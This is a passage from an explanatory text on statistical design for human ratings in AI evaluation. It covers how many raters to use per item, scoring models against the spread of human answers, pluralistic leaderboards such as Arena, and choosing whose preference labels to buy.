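The best defence of using one rater per item, as OpenAI did for most InstructGPT comparisons, is that the same number of ratings covers more items. This can also help in training, because extra items show the reward model more kinds of text. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a proof by Dorner and Hardt that, under particular assumptions about binary comparisons, labelling new items can be better than relabelling old ones if the budget is large enough.

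The argument assumes that only judgements cost money. If preparing an item costs c_item and each judgement costs c_rater, the most precise estimate for a given sum comes from

K = √((c_item · σ²_rater) / (c_rater · σ²_item)).

In the example, if an expert has to write each prompt and this costs eight times as much as a judgement, the best K is 4.

The formula also assumes that judgements of different items are independent, which isn't true if a few raters judge all the items. Suppose some raters like A's style more than others do, so that the share of choices going to A has a standard deviation of ten percentage points across raters. If 40 people make the 1,000 judgements, the standard error rises from 1.6 to 2.2 points. Hiring more people would reduce this extra error, but giving the same 40 people more items would not.

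### Learning about individual items

One rater per item is a poor choice if the developer wants to know what people think of a particular response. If 60% of the population prefers response y, a majority of three raters will prefer y with probability

0.6³ + 3 · 0.6² · 0.4 = 0.648.

A single rater would get the majority's view right 60% of the time, so using three raters triples the cost but makes the label right less than five percentage points more often. The standard error of the vote share with K raters is √(0.6 · 0.4/K), or 0.28 with three raters and 0.15 with ten. The table also shows how often raters would vote unanimously on an item that splits the population evenly.

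| Raters | Majority verdict correct (60–40 split) | Standard error of vote share (60–40 split) | Raters all agree (50–50 split) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.49 | 100% |
| 3 | 65% | 0.28 | 25% |
| 5 | 68% | 0.22 | 6% |
| 11 | 75% | 0.15 | 0.1% |
| 25 | 85% | 0.10 | almost never |
| 101 | 98% | 0.05 | almost never |

Three to five raters per item, as in HelpSteer2, are enough to estimate how often people disagree on average, but often too few to identify which items they disagree on.

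A developer can use a pilot study to choose K. The reliability of items' average scores is the share of their variance that reflects real differences between items, σ²_item / (σ²_item + σ²_rater/K). To reach a reliability of 0.75, K must be at least three times σ²_rater/σ²_item, which is six raters in the earlier example. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of how creatively language models draw, applied this rule to a pilot with 30 drawings. It calculated that it needed 12 raters per drawing to judge creativity and eight to judge whether the subject was recognisable. It used cautious estimates, because a pilot that small can easily make raters look more consistent than they are.

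The number of raters doesn't have to be the same for every item. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests assigning more raters to items that are likely to divide people and fewer to items nearly everyone agrees on. Its models were moderately successful at predicting from an item's text how much its ratings would vary. But they often underestimated the disagreement on items where raters took opposite sides, which are the items that most need extra raters.

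### Scoring a model against all the answers

Benchmarks that keep only the majority label can reward misplaced certainty, because the label doesn't record the size of the majority. Suppose 60% of people call a comment toxic. A model that gives a 60% chance of "toxic" and one that gives 100% both match the majority label. A model that gives 45% gets no credit, although 45% is closer to the true share than 100% is.

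A developer can instead compare the model's probabilities with the share of people who gave each answer. One measure, total variation, is half the sum of the absolute differences. It is 0 for the model that gives 60%, 0.40 for the one that gives 100%, and 0.15 for the one that gives 45%.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, studied how the choice of measure affects the best number of raters. The researchers, from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, used five sets of ratings. These covered toxic comments, the safety of chatbot conversations (DICES), offensive text judged by people in 21 countries (D3code), and two questions about tweets on jobs. They fitted statistical distributions to the ratings and used them in a simulator, which works in four steps:

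1. Generate K human answers to each of N items.
2. Generate answers from model A, which follow the same distribution as people's, and from model B, whose distribution is slightly distorted.
3. Score both models against the human answers.
4. Mix the two models' answers at random to see how often chance alone would give A such a large lead.

For each measure, the researchers looked for the smallest total number of human judgements that made A's lead statistically significant, and for the K that gave the clearest result with that total. The table shows their results for one size of distortion:

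| Ratings | Accuracy: judgements | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: judgements | Total variation: raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Jobs, question 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Jobs, question 3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

Accuracy means agreement with the most common human answer. One or two raters per item gave the best accuracy in four of the five cases. The fifth had 12 possible answers, so finding the most common one may take many raters. For total variation, the best number was always 40 or more.

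Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few to measure the range of opinion, which often takes more than ten. For accuracy, they too recommend more items instead of more raters.

The designs that did best on total variation would make strange benchmarks because they have only one to eight items (total judgements divided by raters per item). That can be enough in a simulator that distorts all of model B's answers in the same general way, but real models have different strengths, and eight items are too few to tell which model is better overall.

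Adding raters per item also doesn't steadily improve results. In one simulation with 2,500 judgements in total, comparing models by total variation identified the better one 86% of the time with one rater per item, 77% with ten and 87% with 250. A developer who moves from one rater per item to ten without a larger budget may therefore do worse. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested their recommendations on newly collected ratings.

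The simulator also gave every item new raters, whereas real raters usually judge many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled real ratings to allow for this. In the toxicity data, the same people had judged each batch of 20 comments. When the metric was accuracy, accounting for the batches raised the number of judgements needed from 500 to 2,500, although one rater per item remained best. When the metric was the average difference between the models' and people's answers, the number needed rose from 500 to 1,000, and the best number of raters per item rose from nine to 20.

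#### A measure that works with one rater

Items need many raters partly because of how total variation measures error. Suppose a single rater judges the comment that 60% of people call toxic. Total variation is then the gap between the model's probability and either 1 or 0. This gap averages 0.48 for the model that correctly gives 60% and 0.40 for the overconfident model that gives 100%, so the worse model gets the better score.

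Squared error doesn't have this fault. If a share p of people gives an answer and the model gives it probability q, the average squared error against the vote share of K raters is

(p − q)² + p(1 − p)/K.

The second term comes from the choice of raters and is the same for every model, so the model closest to the true share has the lowest error on average for any K. With one rater, the correct model has an average error of 0.24 and the overconfident one 0.40. The difference between two models' squared errors is again an average over items, so for a fixed number of judgements, one rater per item gives the most precise comparison. This comparison requires models that output probabilities, but the simulated models in *Forest vs Tree* produced only individual answers.

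One rater per item can show which of two models is closer to people's true views, but a second rater helps measure how far a model is from those views. With only one, the developer can't separate the model's error from the variation among raters. Suppose the ratings are yes or no, and p is the share of people who would say yes to an item. Half the rate at which two raters disagree then estimates the average of p(1 − p), which the developer can subtract from the model's mean squared error against individual ratings.

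### What one leaderboard score hides

Leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, reduce many users' votes to one score per model. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of users rank them in alphabetical order and 40% in the reverse order. A second population has more varied rankings but the same win rates, so a Bradley–Terry fit puts a, b and c on top for both. If users try only those three, everyone in the second population will find their favourite, but 40% of users in the first will try the three models they like least.

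One proposed standard, local stability, requires that for every k, no more than 1/k of users prefer some lower-ranked model to all of the top k. The first population's ranking fails at k = 3, because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to a, b and c. Putting f in the top three would fix this.

To test the standard, Haghtalab and colleagues simulated users whose preferences clustered around Arena's rankings for 20 categories of prompt. The Bradley–Terry ranking failed for the top four and top five models when the clusters were tight, and for the top five when they were looser. An alternative method passed for top lists of every length. It requires each user to make several linked comparisons, with the leaderboard choosing later pairs based on earlier answers. Its proven guarantee is weak because, for a full ranking, it allows at least 64/k of users to prefer an excluded model, which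 rules out nothing unless k exceeds 64.

Real votes show less clearly how much users differ. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 Arena votes and found that 72% of the decisive ones are each cancelled out by an opposite vote on the same two models. This alone doesn't show that users have different tastes. If everyone shared the same view but chose erratically, and the better model won 64% of votes in each pair, 72% of votes would still cancel out.

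Their results by language are more informative. The top five models' ranks within language families differed from their overall ranks by an average of 5 to 14 places. Rankings fitted to one language also predicted that language's votes better than the overall ranking did. A ranking fitted to a small group will match that group's votes partly by chance, but differences between models' scores were much smaller when the researchers grouped votes at random.

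Even so, a model may rank lower in Arabic because it writes worse Arabic rather than because Arabic speakers want something different. Nearly every vote concerns a different prompt, and the data don't identify voters, so nobody can check whether two people would disagree about the same responses. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) finds that Arena votes don't fit a single score per model and links this to how similar two models' answers are, but for the same reasons it can't separate this effect from differences between voters.

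Moondra and colleagues suggest replacing the single ranking with a small set of rankings. They report that five rankings cover 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking. But a vote counts as covered if any ranking in the set predicts it well, so two confident rankings in opposite orders would cover every decisive vote. A fairer test would choose the ranking before seeing the vote, for example based on the user's language.

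### Whose feedback to buy

A developer can also save money by choosing comparisons carefully. In simulations reported in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025), a method that chooses pairs whose outcome is uncertain estimated the values of 100 items with fewer than 2,500 comparisons. Randomly chosen pairs, fitted with a Bradley–Terry model, needed more than 17,500 comparisons to do better. But the simulations assumed that each item has the same true value for every rater. If raters belong to two equally sized camps with opposite preferences, their votes on a pair will always split evenly, and a method that looks for uncertain outcomes may keep choosing such pairs at the developer's expense.

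Some developers have a language model predict each person's choices and pay for human labels only on some comparisons. The predictions may be good for some people and poor for others. In *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), Ding, Gao and colleagues therefore propose welfare-aware preference acquisition, which decides whose labels to buy. It rates how well the training data represent each person as

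U = 1 − average squared error of that person's labels.

The method treats a person's label as error-free and uses three other language models to estimate the error of a predicted label. Suppose the predictor gives a 90% chance that someone prefers the first response. If the other models' average estimate is also 90%, the expected squared error is 0.09. If their average is 50%, the expected squared error is 0.41, so asking the person is more useful.

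The method then repeatedly buys the label with the highest value, which is approximately proportional to

expected error · w · (U + 0.5)^(ρ − 1).

The weight w is higher for members of any group the developer wants to favour. The last factor has no effect at ρ = 1, and lower values of ρ favour people whom the data represent badly. For instance, at ρ = −5, removing the same error counts 58% more for someone with a U of 0.77 than for someone with a U of 0.87.

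The researchers tested the method on fictional people with written profiles, whose preferences came from a synthetic dataset. They bought labels for 20% of comparisons and chose a tenth of the people at random as a priority group. The table shows the average U, in per cent, for one of the four main collections:

| Labels bought | Everyone | Worst-represented tenth | Priority group |
|---|---|---|---|
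| None | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| Random choice | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| Welfare-aware, equal weights, ρ = 1 | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| Welfare-aware, double weight for priority group, ρ = −5 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Doubling the priority group's weight helped that group and slightly hurt the others. The worst-represented people did slightly worse even with ρ at −5, because much of the budget went to the priority group.

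Ding and colleagues then trained models on the labels with direct preference optimisation. With the settings in the last row, buying 20% of the labels gave 75% to 86% of the average improvement from buying them all. But whom the method favoured hardly affected the trained models. Each measure of how well the models predicted people's preferences varied by at most 0.13 percentage points across four settings, while the method beat random choice by at least 0.37 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from finding labels that the predictor was likely to get wrong.

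The method may miss people whom all language models misjudge in the same way. Suppose the predictor and the other models all give a 90% chance that someone prefers the first response, but the true chance is 30%. The estimated error is only 0.09, although the real one is 0.57, so the method is unlikely to ask that person.

### Who the raters represent

All these calculations treat raters as a random sample of the people whose views matter. If 60% of a website's users prefer y but only 45% of the public do, 1,000 votes from users will give a result close to 60%, with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. More votes would reduce the standard error but not the 15-point gap between users and the public. *compar:IA* (2026) warns that the Bradley–Terry leaderboard on the French government's chatbot comparison site depends on who chooses to use the site and what they ask, and describes the rankings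 as indicative.

In *Who is the public?*, Dai (2026) asks whom developers should count as the public when they collect feedback on AI. One answer is the people who use it. Users' conversations and posts show what happens in real use, but often not why they used the model or what happened afterwards. This feedback also leaves out people who are affected by AI but don't use it. Dai mentions polls in which AI experts and users of Anthropic's Claude were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative.

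Researchers can also recruit people for studies and polls, which lets them ask more detailed questions but in a less natural setting. Dai doubts that such participants are typical, since academic studies often pay at most $10 an hour, less than the minimum wage in 30 US states. She still thinks polls are useful for roughly judging public mood.

Developers could also accept reports from anyone who wants to make one, which may reveal problems that no researcher thought to ask about. But people with a complaint have more reason to come forward than people without one, so developers can't tell from a hundred reports whether a hundred users had the same problem or a hundred thousand did.
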